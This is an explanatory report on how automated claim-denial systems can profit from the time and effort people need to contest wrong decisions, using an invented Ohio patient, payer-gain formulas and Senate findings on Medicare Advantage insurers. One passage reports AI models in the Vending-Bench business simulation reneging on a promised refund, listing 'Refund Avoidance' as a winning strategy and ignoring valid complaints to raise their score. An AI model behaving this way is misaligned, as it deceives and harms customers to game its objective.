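# AI systems that profit from the costs people face in contesting decisions

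## Adverse decisions, appeals and the cost of contesting

Insurers, government agencies and their contractors use software to decide, or help decide, who gets paid. A denial is any decision that refuses, reduces or ends a payment or service, or that claims money back. The person can usually challenge it, first by asking the same organisation to review it and then by asking somebody independent. The cost of contesting is the time, paperwork, knowledge of the rules and tolerance for delay that this takes. Many people never contest a denial, and the organisation then keeps the money even if the denial was wrong, so it can gain from its own mistakes. Software makes the problem larger because it can issue thousands of decisions, including mistaken ones, at very little cost each.

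### One claim, from letter to verdict

Ellen Prather is an invented patient in Ohio whose insurer follows real American rules. On 3 March she has an MRI scan of her lower back, and the imaging centre bills her insurer $1,900. The insurer's software approves such scans only when the patient has already had six weeks of physiotherapy. Prather had the physiotherapy but paid the clinic in cash, so the insurer has no record of it. The software rejects the claim as "not medically necessary" without anyone at the insurer having read her medical notes.

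The insurer must then notify Prather of its decision. It has 30 days to decide on care already received, and its letter arrives on 28 March. According to HHS's *Coverage Appeals* (2022), a guide from the US health department for people who help consumers, the insurer must give its reasons and any standard it applied, explain the diagnosis and treatment codes, and describe how to appeal. The guide uses the legal term "adverse benefit determination" for a decision like the one against Prather. Some treatments need prior authorization, meaning that the insurer must approve them beforehand. If the scan had been one of these, Prather would have had her answer within 15 days, and she would now be deciding whether to go without the scan.

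Prather has 180 days to file an internal appeal, which the insurer decides. The HealthCare.gov page *Internal appeals* advises people to keep every letter, to add supporting documents such as a doctor's letter, and to note the date and time of each phone call and the name and title of whoever answered. *Sludge Audits* (Sunstein, 2019) values an hour at about $27, a figure that US agencies have used. If the appeal takes Prather eleven hours, her time is worth roughly $300. For a $1,900 bill, the appeal is worth making if she thinks she has better than about a one-in-six chance of winning. For a $140 blood test, the same eleven hours would be worth about twice what she could recover, so it would be sensible not to appeal even if the denial was wrong and she was certain to win.

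Prather appeals on 9 May. Insurers have 60 days to answer an appeal about care already received, according to HealthCare.gov (the HHS guide lists 30 days, with one possible 15-day extension). Her insurer answers on 6 July and upholds the denial because the clinic sent the dates of her visits but no treatment notes. If she had insurance through an employer, she might now have to appeal internally a second time, according to *Has Your Health Insurer Denied Payment for a Medical Service?*, a page from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

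Instead she goes to independent review, in which a body outside the organisation re-examines the denial. Under the rules on HealthCare.gov's *External Review* page, she has four months to file, the reviewer has 45 days to decide, any fee is capped at $25, and the insurer must accept the result. The list of what qualifies includes denials that involve medical judgement, but not disputes over whether the plan offers a benefit at all. Prather files on 20 July, this time with the treatment notes. The reviewer finds for her on 31 August, and in September the insurer pays the money it has owed since March.

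If she had lost, she could still have sued, as Terms.law's *Understanding Your Appeal Rights* notes, but few people would go to court over $1,900. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists cost, time and ignorance of legal rights as the barriers that keep people from challenging automated decisions in court.

If she had ignored the letter, her right to appeal would have lapsed in late September and the denial would have stood. A default reversal is a rule change that would make inaction favour her, because the denial could not stand until the insurer took some further step.

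### Appeal rate, reversal rate, error rate

Suppose Prather's insurer issues 1,000 denials like hers in a year, 60 people challenge them, and 36 of those succeed wholly or in part. The appeal rate, the share of denials that are challenged, is 6%. The reversal rate, the share of challenged denials that are overturned wholly or in part, is 60%. Attrition is the loss of people at each step between receiving a denial and getting it reversed. In this example, most of it happens before people file the first appeal form.

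The error rate is the share of all denials, challenged or not, that were wrong under the applicable rules. Neither percentage measures it, because nobody has re-examined the other 940 denials. Estimating it would require a random re-review, an audit in which reviewers re-decide a random sample of all 1,000 denials, including those that were not appealed.

Contestability is the degree to which a person can in practice challenge a decision and have it corrected, though the term has no settled meaning. Lyons and her co-authors analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework and found agreement that contestability protects individuals, but no consensus on what it is. Prather had a formal right to contest her denial from the day it arrived, but how contestable it was in practice depended on her eleven hours.

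### What contesting costs

The usual vocabulary for such costs comes from research on public benefits. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divided the burden that people bear in dealing with the state into three kinds:

- **Learning costs** are the effort of finding out that a programme or a right exists and whether it applies. In one survey they cite, 43% of the people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US tax benefit for low-paid workers, had never heard of it.
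- **Compliance costs** are the forms, the documents and the hours. When researchers helped families fill in applications for federal student aid, both applications and college enrolment rose sharply.
- **Psychological costs** include stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's own affairs. Some Americans who could have had food stamps told interviewers that they did not want other shoppers to see them paying with them.

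*Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) still uses all three categories, and describes psychological costs more broadly as emotional responses to dealing with the state. Herd and Moynihan wrote about governments, but a private insurer imposes the same costs. Prather faced all three kinds. She had to learn what an internal appeal was, chase a clinic for its notes, and argue with a company that had told her in writing that her treatment was unnecessary.

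Moynihan and his co-authors accept that a burdensome rule can serve a legitimate purpose, such as keeping ineligible people out of a programme. They are more interested in who carries the burden, which they think is often a deliberate political choice. In Prather's case, somebody had to obtain the physiotherapy notes. The insurer could have telephoned the clinic, but its procedures left the call to her.

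They also warn against assuming that people carefully calculate how to spend their time. People put off effort even when the later reward is large, and they tend to stay in their current situation. A step that looks trivial to the administrator who designed it can therefore have a dramatic effect. For this reason, the $300 estimate of Prather's costs is probably too low to predict what she or anyone else would do.

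### Sludge

In behavioural economics, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" for small changes that steer people towards better choices without removing any options. Thaler (2018), in *Nudge, not sludge*, applied "sludge" to activities that are "essentially nudging for evil". Thaler told a reporter for Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels* that sludge has two defining marks, "Friction and bad intentions." Friction is not always essential, though. Newall (2022), in *What is sludge?*, points out that Thaler's examples include Bernie Madoff's Ponzi scheme, which lured people in without putting any obstacle in their way.

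Sunstein's *Sludge Audits* defines sludge as excessive or unjustified friction, whether an institution imposes it deliberately or by accident. In one example, a phone company offers a $200 mail-in rebate. The company knows, and is pleased, that the offer will attract buyers and that many of them will never send in the form. The rebate works much like an unappealed denial, since the company keeps the money it owes if the customer never files the paperwork to claim it.

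For denials Sunstein's version is the more useful one. An outsider can count forms and time phone queues, but can seldom see a motive.

### Carelessness, screening and saving money

The difficulty of seeing motives matters because at least three different situations produce the same letter, the same form and the same wait.

Sometimes nobody intended the friction. Whoever wrote the rule that caught Prather may not have thought of patients who pay cash. A guest essay in Moynihan's newsletter, *When policymakers add administrative burdens while expanding access*, describes one common origin of burdens as "benign neglect", an accumulation of small decisions whose effect nobody foresaw. In a McKinsey interview, *Much anew about ‘nudging’* (2021), Thaler observes that American states' priority rules for COVID-19 vaccines were well meant but still added sludge. Sunstein finds deliberate sludge morally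 worse, but thinks the inadvertent kind can be particularly damaging.

Other friction is meant to screen out weak claims, and economists have a serious argument for it. Zeckhauser (2020), in *Strategic sorting*, calls a burden that yields no benefit to others an "ordeal" and asks when imposing one might be worthwhile. Insured patients pay only a fraction of what their care costs, so they tend to overuse it. Zeckhauser imagines a free clinic whose long queue sorts patients without the clinic needing to know anything about them. People who are mildly ill stay at home, people who value their time highly pay for faster care elsewhere, and the clinic treats the seriously ill patients it was set up to serve.

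Nir Eyal, Paul Romain and Christopher Robertson make a related ethical case for "rationing through inconvenience" (summarised in Carl Coleman's 2020 review for Jotwell). They argue that inconvenience leaves the choice with the patient and may burden the poor less than charges do, since everyone has the same twenty-four hours in a day. Applied to appeals, the argument would be that the effort deters people with hopeless cases but not those with a strong case and a lot at stake, and that this lowers everyone else's premiums.

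According to Zeckhauser, the sorting works only if waiting burdens different people about equally. Waiting is harder for a very sick single parent with three young children, or for a worker who loses pay by the hour. In a Canadian study that Zeckhauser cites, longer waits for eating disorder treatment led more patients to drop out, and some of those with the riskiest histories missed care. Harvard's Mark Shepard and a co-author found that enrolment in a health insurance programme fell by 33% when the programme stopped enrolling people automatically and added one step. The step disproportionately shut out young, healthy and economically disadvantaged people.

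Those studies concern access to care and insurance. When appealing a denial is a hassle, who appeals depends on how much people stand to gain and how much time they have, and only loosely on whether the denial was wrong. Someone with good evidence is more likely to win and so has more reason to try, which gives the screening argument some force. But the mistake about the physiotherapy would have been just as wrong on a $140 bill, and it would have stood because the amount was too small to be worth an appeal.

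In the remaining situation, the payer knows that the friction stops valid claims and keeps the friction because abandoned claims save money. A commercial insurer or a Medicare Advantage plan (a private plan that the US government pays to cover people entitled to Medicare) keeps what it does not spend, which may become profit. A vendor may earn a fee that is a share of the spending it prevents, and a benefits agency saves public money.

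Eyal and his colleagues' ethical defence of inconvenience covers only burdens that steer people towards choices the health system prefers on grounds such as fairness or efficiency. Coleman notes that this leaves out barriers meant to raise payers' profits. In practice, the two kinds of burden are hard to tell apart. Zeckhauser does not count a phone menu as an ordeal if the staff wages it saves are worth more than the time callers lose. An insurer's phone menu may save wages and also save claim payments because some callers with valid claims give up, and the insurer never has to work out which saving is larger.

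Evidence from inside the organisation can show whether wrongful denials are careless or deliberate, which the denial letter cannot. This evidence includes contracts that pay a vendor more when denials stand, and what managers did after learning that a rule was rejecting valid claims. If an insurer discovers the gap in its physiotherapy rule and doesn't fix it, it can no longer attribute the resulting denials to carelessness.

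### What counts as an AI system

The simplest software in these cases, such as the program that rejected Prather's scan, applies fixed rules that compare a claim with a record or a threshold. More complex systems use statistical models trained on past cases to estimate, for example, how many days of nursing care a patient will need, and the payer stops paying around then. The most complex use language models, which can read medical notes, summarise them, recommend a decision and write the letter. Lyons and her colleagues point out that some systems decide alone while others only inform a human decision. Both kinds belong here because a member of staff who approves whatever the program recommends adds little scrutiny.

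A matching rule belongs in this report, even if some readers would not call it AI, because the payer gains from decisions that are easy to issue and hard to contest, however sophisticated the program is. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Identifying and Reducing Burdens in Administrative Processes* (2023), a submission to a US federal advisory body, describes a "time tax" that automated screening imposes when people must open new accounts, learn new policies or try to correct wrong results. A crude program can impose that tax as easily as an advanced one, and a language model that read the clinic's notes might even have paid Prather's claim at once.

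The type of system affects what a person has to argue against. Prather could defeat a fixed rule with one document, once she knew what the rule was. A prediction based on thousands of other patients contains no single fact to correct, so she would have to show that she differs from them. A language model can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the decision was made, so an appellant who rebuts it point by point may not address the real reason for the decision.

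## How a wrong denial can pay

If Ellen Prather had thrown her denial letter away, her insurer would have kept $1,900 that it owed. Whether denials like hers make money on average depends on how many people contest them, how often those people win, and what each challenge costs the insurer. A formula combining these quantities shows which claims become profitable to deny when insurers automate.

### When an appeal is worth the trouble

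Write V for the amount at stake, p for the claimant's own estimate of the chance of winning, and k for the cost of contesting. A claimant who thinks only about money appeals when

p × V > k

Prather's eleven hours make k roughly $300. If she thought she had an 80% chance of winning, she would appeal if the bill were above $375 and drop anything smaller.

The payer has some influence over both sides of the inequality. Its forms, deadlines and phone queues make up much of k. Its letter affects p, since a patient who reads that her scan was "not medically necessary" may assume that a doctor reviewed it. A hospital billing office that files appeals every week has a far lower k than a patient appealing for the first time, so hospitals probably contest denials that cost them money more often than patients contest denials that leave them with the bill. The inequality is only a rough guide, because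 people put off appeals worth making and a few appeal out of annoyance.

### What the payer keeps

Now suppose a payer wrongly denies a valid claim for V instead of paying it at once. Let a be the appeal rate, w the chance that an appeal succeeds, h the payer's cost of handling one appeal, and c its cost of issuing the denial. The payer has to hand over V after all in a share a × w of cases, so its expected gain is

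G = V(1 − a × w) − a × h − c

A payer that wrongly denies a $1,000 claim can expect to gain $887 if 12% of denials are appealed, 80% of appeals succeed, each appeal costs $100 to handle, and each denial costs $5 to issue. Successful appeals return an average of 9.6% of the money to claimants, which leaves the payer $904. From that, the payer spends an average of $12 per denial on appeals and $5 on issuing the denial.

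These numbers are all illustrative. The table varies the appeal rate and the cost of issuing a denial, keeps the other two inputs fixed, and adds a $140 blood test for comparison. The $150 figure represents the cost of having a doctor spend part of an hour on the file.

| Appeal rate | $1,000 claim, denial costs $5 | $1,000 claim, denial costs $150 | $140 claim, denial costs $5 | $140 claim, denial costs $150 |
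|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $986 | $841 | $133 | −$12 |
| 12% | $887 | $742 | $110 | −$35 |
| 50% | $545 | $400 | $29 | −$116 |
| 100% | $95 | −$50 | −$77 | −$222 |

On the $1,000 claim, a payer that uses software still profits from wrong denials even if everyone appeals, because reviewers uphold one in five of those wrong denials. More appeals shrink the profit substantially, but they don't remove it unless reviewers also get better at spotting mistakes.

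At ordinary appeal rates, denying the large claim is very profitable even after paying for a doctor's time, so automation makes little difference. For the blood test, the cost of the doctor's time turns a profit into a loss. With a 12% appeal rate, the smallest claim worth denying is about $179 when a denial costs $150 to issue and about $19 when it costs $5. Cheap software therefore makes it profitable to deny small claims, which people have the least reason to contest.

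Internal figures from CVS, the pharmacy and insurance company that owns Aetna, show that a reviewer's time costs far less than a hospital bill. The figures appear in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, who analysed documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. In October 2022 CVS estimated that 225,000 denials of inpatient claims had saved it $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 each. Automating the approval of up to 174,000 initial reviews would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 per review. The $2.5 billion includes savings from correct denials, so it can't serve as an estimate of G.

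The formula leaves several things out. A patient who goes without treatment may come back sicker and cost the same insurer more. The insurer also earns interest on disputed money while an appeal runs. A fine for each wrong denial would reduce the gain, and a large enough fine would eliminate it.

### Policy, tuning and training data

A positive G doesn't prove that anyone set out to collect it. The most direct way to collect it deliberately is to design the complaints process so that people give up. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models companies that limit what front-line staff may pay out, so that a customer who wants more has to escalate the claim and put up with extra hassle. An article on the research, *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), describes a company whose agents could offer only a replacement or news of an order, and told callers who insisted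 on a refund to ring the US headquarters during business hours. Some callers never did, and the company kept the money.

According to a University of Minnesota summary of the study, added hassle discourages people with less severe complaints as well as those with illegitimate ones, so it both screens out illegitimate claims and saves money on valid ones.

Decisions about prior authorization can involve the same mixture. The agenda for a March 2022 CVS meeting recorded that the company had "de-prioritized" a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the loss of savings was "too large to move forward." This is good evidence that money drove the decision, but it doesn't show what share of the savings came from valid claims.

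#### Tuning on net savings

A payer can also reach the same result by adjusting software until its accounts look best. In 2019 CVS tested a model that estimated how likely its staff were to approve an inpatient request. Requests that scored high enough would be approved automatically and the rest would go to staff, so the model itself denied nothing. CVS had trained it on requests from 2017 and most of 2018, then tested it on later requests at two settings.

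The setting called "Maximize savings" approved a request automatically only if the staff time saved was worth more than the expected cost of approving something that staff would have denied. "Maximize auto-approvals" kept approving requests until the total savings equaled the total expected cost. Across nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests, the first setting saved a net $3.6 million or so, and the second lost a net amount of more than $400,000. Most of the difference came from what CVS called the "Mistake" rate, which was 1.5% at the first setting and 2.1% at the second.

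A "Mistake" here was an approval that CVS personnel thought should have been a denial. The calculation did not count the opposite error, in which a valid request went to staff and was denied. Such a denial would have looked like an avoided loss. Because wrong denials did not reduce the total the team was trying to improve, the calculation could favor them even if nobody involved wanted them. Mistakes were ten times as common for post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that follow a hospital stay, as for acute admissions, and a later presentation suggested automatic approval for only 2% of post-acute requests. CVS began using the model in May 2023, for skilled nursing facilities only.

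A newer kind of system can find such savings without a team adjusting the threshold. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a simulation in which an AI model runs a vending machine business for a year, deals with problems such as refund demands, and is scored on its final bank balance. Inc. reported in early 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to pay it. The model later listed "Refund Avoidance" among the strategies that had worked. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 in the same simulation while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

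Models don't always behave this way. Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that the model released between those two misbehaved less and earned less, apparently to avoid being penalised. No real customer lost money in these runs, but a payer that told an AI agent to minimise spending on claims, and scored it only on that, would set up much the same test.

#### When silence counts as agreement

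Training data can push software towards denials that people don't appeal, even if nobody gives it a savings target. A machine-learning model learns from past cases, each labelled with the right answer. For a denial, the label should record whether the decision was correct under the rules, but the payer usually finds that out only if somebody appeals.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) write in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that it arises when "historical decision making blinds us to the true outcome for certain instances." The standard example is bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that defendant would have turned up for trial.

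Mistakes are even harder to detect in insurance claims than in decisions about releasing defendants. A court can see what happens after it releases a defendant, but a payer doesn't learn whether a claim was valid by paying it. When it denies a claim, it learns nothing until the claimant acts, so it finds out about its mistakes only from people who can spare eleven hours to contest a denial.

Suppose a payer issues 1,000 denials to people who have a relative to help with paperwork and 1,000 to people who live alone, and 400 in each group are wrong. Of those wrongly denied, 30% appeal in the first group and 5% in the second, and every appeal succeeds. The payer's records now contain 120 known errors for people with help and 20 for people living alone. If the payer records every unappealed denial as correct, a model trained on those records will estimate that denials of people living alone are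 one-sixth as likely to be wrong, although the two groups had identical error rates. The model will recommend more denials for people living alone, few of them will appeal, and the next round of training data will seem to confirm the pattern. This can happen even if the records don't show who lives alone, because age, address and type of claim can serve as proxies.

Statistical corrections exist, but they rely on assumptions that appeals tend to violate. De-Arteaga and her co-authors explain that the usual corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail in this setting, and they propose using cases on which experts consistently agree. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes this approach as filling in a missing label as negative when several decision-makers reliably reject that sort of case. This is reasonable if the experts judge independently,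 but experts who all follow the same faulty physiotherapy rule will agree on the same wrong answer.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how much can be learned from records that lack information the original decision-maker saw. For some measures, the answer is only a range. Getting a single number requires assuming, among other things, that cases with known outcomes resemble cases with unknown outcomes that look the same on paper. That assumption is doubtful because people who appeal are likely to have better evidence than people who don't. Without it, the true error rate in the earlier example of 1,000 denials, 60 appeals and 36 reversals could lie anywhere from 3.6% to 97.6%, even if every appeal reached the right answer.

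### Predicting who will appeal

A payer would benefit from knowing in advance who will appeal. If appeals always succeed, a payer that wrongly denies a $1,000 claim loses $105 if the claimant appeals and gains $995 if the claimant does not.

No public evidence shows a deployed system that picks out people for denial because they are unlikely to appeal, but there is evidence that large insurers have wanted to predict appeals. In December 2022 a working group at UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, met to discuss using machine learning on post-acute cases, where it was seeing many appeals and reversals. A follow-up meeting the next month ended with the question of whether the company could "flag" requests resembling those that had led to appeals.

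The stated purpose was "making the correct decision early in the process", and some of what the group discussed fits that, such as collecting fuller clinical information at the start. After reading the emails, the subcommittee's staff thought the effort may have been aimed at denials likely to be appealed, rather than at wrongful denials in general. An insurer that corrects its decisions only for patients likely to appeal reduces its appeal costs and its embarrassing reversal rate, and still keeps the money from patients it wrongly denies who don't appeal. But the emails record an idea under discussion, and they don't show which version the company would have built.

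A March 2020 CVS presentation listed predicting the volume of appeals as a "top priority". The company had already gathered the data, but it never put the model into use. The forecast could have had a routine purpose, such as deciding how many appeals staff to hire.

### The economist's case for nitpicking

Economists have long wondered why insurers haggle over honest claims. People buy insurance for predictability, and haggling makes cover less predictable, so competition should reward insurers that simply pay. *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2012) offers an explanation based on fraud.

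In one model, an insurer can detect false claims only by auditing them, and audits cost money. If the insurer could make a binding commitment to audit a fixed share of claims, it could deter fraud altogether. But once nobody cheats, audits only waste money, so the insurer is tempted to stop, and fraud becomes profitable again. The market settles where just enough claims are false to make auditing worthwhile.

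Suppose a claim is worth $1,000 and an audit costs $100. If audits save money only by exposing fraud, the insurer needs at least 10% of claims to be false before it will bother. Now let the insurer use whatever else an audit turns up, such as a missing receipt or an exclusion in the small print, to trim honest claims by an average of 5%. Auditing an honest claim now brings in $50. Writing s for the share of claims that are false, the audit breaks even when

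s × $1,000 + (1 − s) × $50 = $100

which gives s of about 5.3%. Nitpicking has roughly halved the fraud. If the insurer trims honest claims by 10%, every audit pays for itself and fraud disappears. Lower fraud means lower premiums, and in the model some nitpicking leaves policyholders better off overall, even though any one of them may lose part of a valid claim. The result survives when nitpicking makes customers feel more entitled to cheat. The version that Bourgeon and Picard (2014) published in the *American Economic Review* keeps the conclusion that some nitpicking is socially optimal where fraud is a concern.

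The argument is ingenious and shows that competition alone may not get rid of nitpicking, but it is narrower than the title suggests. Bourgeon and Picard call nitpicking a second-best strategy, which would be pointless if insurers could make their audits credible through reputation or by handing them to an independent body. An insurer that could commit to auditing would instead pay honest claimants a bonus for going through an audit. Even without commitment, the best policy in the model caps the cuts, sometimes below what the law would allow.

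Two of the model's assumptions fit automated denials badly. The first is that customers understand how nitpicky each insurer is and get the savings back through premiums in a competitive market. Prather could hardly have looked up how her insurer treated people who paid for physiotherapy in cash. More seriously, the model treats the cuts as useful because they pay for audits, but Prather's insurer denied her claim without examining anything. A rule that saves money without an inspection gives the insurer no new reason to inspect, so it doesn't produce the anti-fraud benefit.

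The law can limit the haggling. *Nitpicky Insurers and the Law of Contracts* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2017) describes a system in which an insurer may challenge a claim, but a court weighs the evidence on the balance of probabilities and can reject a weak objection. The threat of court is weak for bills like Prather's, because few people would sue over them.

### Ordeals, and who gives up

In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) give the classic defence of making people go to trouble. They consider a government that wants to help people in need but can't observe need directly. One applicant would get 100 units of benefit from a payment and another only 10. If applying takes each of them 11 units of effort, the first still comes out 89 ahead and applies, while the second would end up one unit worse off and doesn't apply. Nichols and Zeckhauser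 call this effort an ordeal. It is worthwhile because the government no longer pays the second applicant and can afford to give more to the first.

The effort of appealing can likewise separate valid claims from bad ones without the payer reviewing either. Suppose two people are each denied $1,000, and appealing would take effort that each values at $300. The person with a valid claim has an 80% chance of winning, so an appeal is worth $800 on average and she files. The person with a bad claim has a 10% chance, so an appeal is worth $100 on average and he doesn't file.

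Nichols and Zeckhauser add the condition that the burden must impose "substantially greater costs on impostors than on intended recipients." Their own example does not quite meet this condition, since both applicants bear the same 11 units and the difference in benefit separates them. In either case, the deserving must be more willing to persist than impostors.

Appeals can easily fail to meet that condition. If the woman with the valid claim is ill, works shifts and reads English slowly, her cost may be $900, and she gives up an appeal she would probably win. A practised claimant who can appeal with $50 of effort will file even with a 10% chance of winning. And if the denial is for $300 instead of $1,000, the valid appeal is worth only $240 against $300 of effort, so both people drop out and the burden doesn't separate valid claims from invalid ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser concede that any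 workable restriction will miss some impostors and shut out some of the people it was meant to help, though how often real burdens do so is an empirical question.

The two cases also differ in who gets the savings, which the arithmetic doesn't show. In their scheme, the money saved goes back to people in need as larger payments. A payer that keeps the money puts the same burden on the woman with the valid claim and gives her nothing in return.

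### What limits the gain

Even when wrong denials are this profitable, insurers don't deny every claim, partly because customers would leave. Zhu told the *Minneapolis Star Tribune*, as reported by RetailWire, that companies competing for market share often prioritize customer service. An insurer known for refusing valid claims should likewise lose business to one that pays them.

That pressure works only if buyers can see the denials. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for prior authorization requests in Medicare Advantage rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% overall, but from 8.7% to 22.7% for post-acute care. Only the overall rate was public, so a 70-year-old comparing plans would not have seen the increase in post-acute denials.

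Later figures don't suggest that bad publicity fixed this. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cite federal inspectors' findings for June 2024. The company denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, against an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. It denied 12.9% of skilled nursing requests, up slightly from 12.6% in 2022, and reversed 99.7% of the skilled nursing denials that people appealed. By June 2024, critical press coverage had been running for more than a year. The subcommittee's own report came out four months later, so these figures can't show whether it had any effect. The inspectors said it was unclear why some insurers denied so much more than others.

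Patients did not leave the big insurers either. The three largest held 32% of Medicare Advantage enrolment in 2008 and 58% in 2023. Hospitals have been quicker to react, because they see thousands of denials and know who issues them. In a March 2024 survey cited by the subcommittee's staff, 19% of health systems had stopped accepting at least one Medicare Advantage plan in the previous year. Members who can't use their local hospital will eventually complain to their insurer, but this protects patients best where the hospital, rather than the patient, is losing money.

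#### The medical loss ratio

American law also limits how much of the premium an insurer may keep. The medical loss ratio is the share of premium income that an insurer spends on care and on improving its quality. The Affordable Care Act sets a minimum of 80% for individual and small-group insurance and 85% for large groups, and insurers that fall short must refund the difference to customers. Medicare Advantage plans also have an 85% minimum, but they repay the difference to the government.

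An insurer with $100 million in premiums, an 85% minimum and $88 million in expected claims keeps $2 million if denials bring claims down to $86 million. If denials bring claims down to $83 million, it keeps $3 million and must return the other $2 million. So the rule removes the reward only for denials that take claims below the minimum. It may also weaken an insurer's long-term interest in cutting costs, because 15% of a larger premium is more money. But in an expensive year, when claims are well over the minimum, an insurer keeps every dollar it denies, and managers are likely to be looking hardest for savings.

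#### When the administrator doesn't keep the money

Many large American employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. The medical loss ratio rule doesn't cover these self-funded plans, but the administrator has less to gain, because the unspent money belongs to the employer. The formula needs one more term for this. Let r be the share of the savings that the decision-maker keeps:

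G = r × V(1 − a × w) − a × h − c

An administrator on a flat fee has an r of zero. In the original $1,000 example, it loses $17 on each wrong denial, the cost of issuing the denial and handling the occasional appeal, so it would do better to pay the claim.

A small share of the savings is enough to reverse that. If each denial costs $5, the administrator breaks even by keeping just under 2% of the savings. If a doctor reviews each case for $150, it would need to keep about 18%. When decisions are cheap, even a weak incentive can make wrong denials profitable. This matters wherever a vendor's fee depends on how much spending it prevents, as in Medicare's WISeR pilot. Even a flat-fee administrator may want to look frugal when the employer's contract comes up for renewal. The employer gains from each denial but also has to face the worker who received it, and can often tell the administrator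 to pay.

If keeping the money were the main reason for denials, self-funded plans should see fewer of them. One CVS chart suggests the difference may be small. It attributed most of the savings from inpatient reviews in the company's commercial business to denied admissions, and a note called the trend "consistent across lines of business and funding types." "Funding types" presumably means insured and self-funded plans. The trend could be consistent because CVS applied the same medical standards to everyone, as a fair reviewer would, or because it was simpler to run one system built around the plans where denials saved it money. Re-reviewing a random sample of decisions from both kinds of plan under a single administrator would help distinguish these explanations.

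## Where people give up: notices, paperwork, phone lines and chatbots

The formula for the payer's gain uses a single number for the appeal rate, but an appeal takes several steps. The person has to open the letter, understand it, learn that she can appeal, collect evidence and reach somebody who will accept it. Then she has to wait for an answer and, if she loses, decide whether to go on. Someone who stops at any step gets nothing. Ellen Prather did all of this and got her $1,900 about six months after the scan.

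### How small losses compound

Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 10,000 valid claims, and people get through the process at the following invented rates.

| Step | Share who get past it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the letter and understands it | 80% | 8,000 |
| Finds out that an appeal is possible | 75% | 6,000 |
| Collects the evidence | 60% | 3,600 |
| Reaches somebody and files on time | 80% | 2,880 |
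| Keeps going until the insurer answers | 90% | 2,592 |
| Wins the internal appeal | 50% | 1,296 |

Another 1,296 people lose the internal appeal. If a quarter of them go on to independent review and all win, that adds 324. The insurer then pays 1,620 of the 10,000 claims and keeps the money for the other 8,380, even though each step before it answers the appeal stops no more than four in ten of the people who reach it.

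Because the rates multiply, changing one changes the final number in the same proportion. If 70% of people collected their evidence instead of 60%, the insurer would pay 1,890 claims instead of 1,620. A payer that wanted fewer appeals could make almost any step slightly harder, and no single form or phone menu would look unreasonable.

In practice the rates depend on one another, because removing an early obstacle may let through people who then stop at the next one. Field studies give some idea of how this works, but most follow people claiming a benefit for the first time. These people face forms and queues similar to those in an appeal, but they haven't yet been refused, so the studies may understate how many people give up after a refusal.

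### Letters

In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the IRS, the US tax agency, to test letters sent to 35,050 Californian tax filers who appeared to qualify for the Earned Income Tax Credit but had not claimed it, even after a first reminder. To claim the credit, recipients only had to sign a one-page worksheet and post it back in a stamped envelope. The typical recipient had an income of about $14,000 and was owed more than $500.

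Only 22% of people claimed. Changing the letter's wording and layout raised the rate from 14% for the control letter to 23% for a simplified version, and to 31% when the simplified letter also showed the range of possible benefits in its headline. Telling people that the worksheet took little time had no effect, and neither did attempts to reduce stigma.

These results fit poorly with the simple rule that people appeal when the expected payment exceeds the cost of contesting. Claiming took very little effort, and people owed larger credits were not much more likely to claim. In an accompanying survey of about 3,000 people on low to moderate incomes, the better letters seemed to work by changing what people believed about their eligibility and the size of the benefit. Respondents already thought the form was quick. Bhargava and Manoli warn that their sample was unusual, since everyone in it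 had already passed up two chances to claim. They also found that complexity did the most harm to the poorest people they wrote to.

An insurer could run the same experiment on its denial letters, but it would have little financial reason to adopt the version that led to more appeals. Miranda Yaver points out in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (2026) that some of the material patients must deal with is written at a 13th-grade (roughly first-year university) reading level.

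### Help with the forms

A clear letter still leaves the reader with the paperwork. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) measured the effect of helping people with it. They identified about 30,000 people aged 60 and over in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them, and randomly divided them into three equal groups. One group got no letter. Another got a letter and a reminder postcard with a state phone number. The third got nearly identical mail, but with the number of a non-profit whose staff filled in the application, helped to collect the documents and dealt with follow-up questions.

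After nine months, 6% of the group without letters had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only letters and 18% of those who got letters and an offer of help. About 30% of people in each of the two groups that got letters phoned in, so most of the difference between those groups arose after the call. The help cost about $60 for each additional person enrolled, compared with $20 for letters alone.

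About three-quarters of applications succeeded in every group, so the letters and helpers had not raised the share of applicants who didn't qualify. The burden of applying had been keeping out eligible people.

Seventy percent of the people offered free help never phoned, although food stamps were worth about $1,500 a year on average to eligible older people, or 15% of household income. The letters had about a fifth less effect without the reminder postcard, which suggests that some people had not got round to calling.

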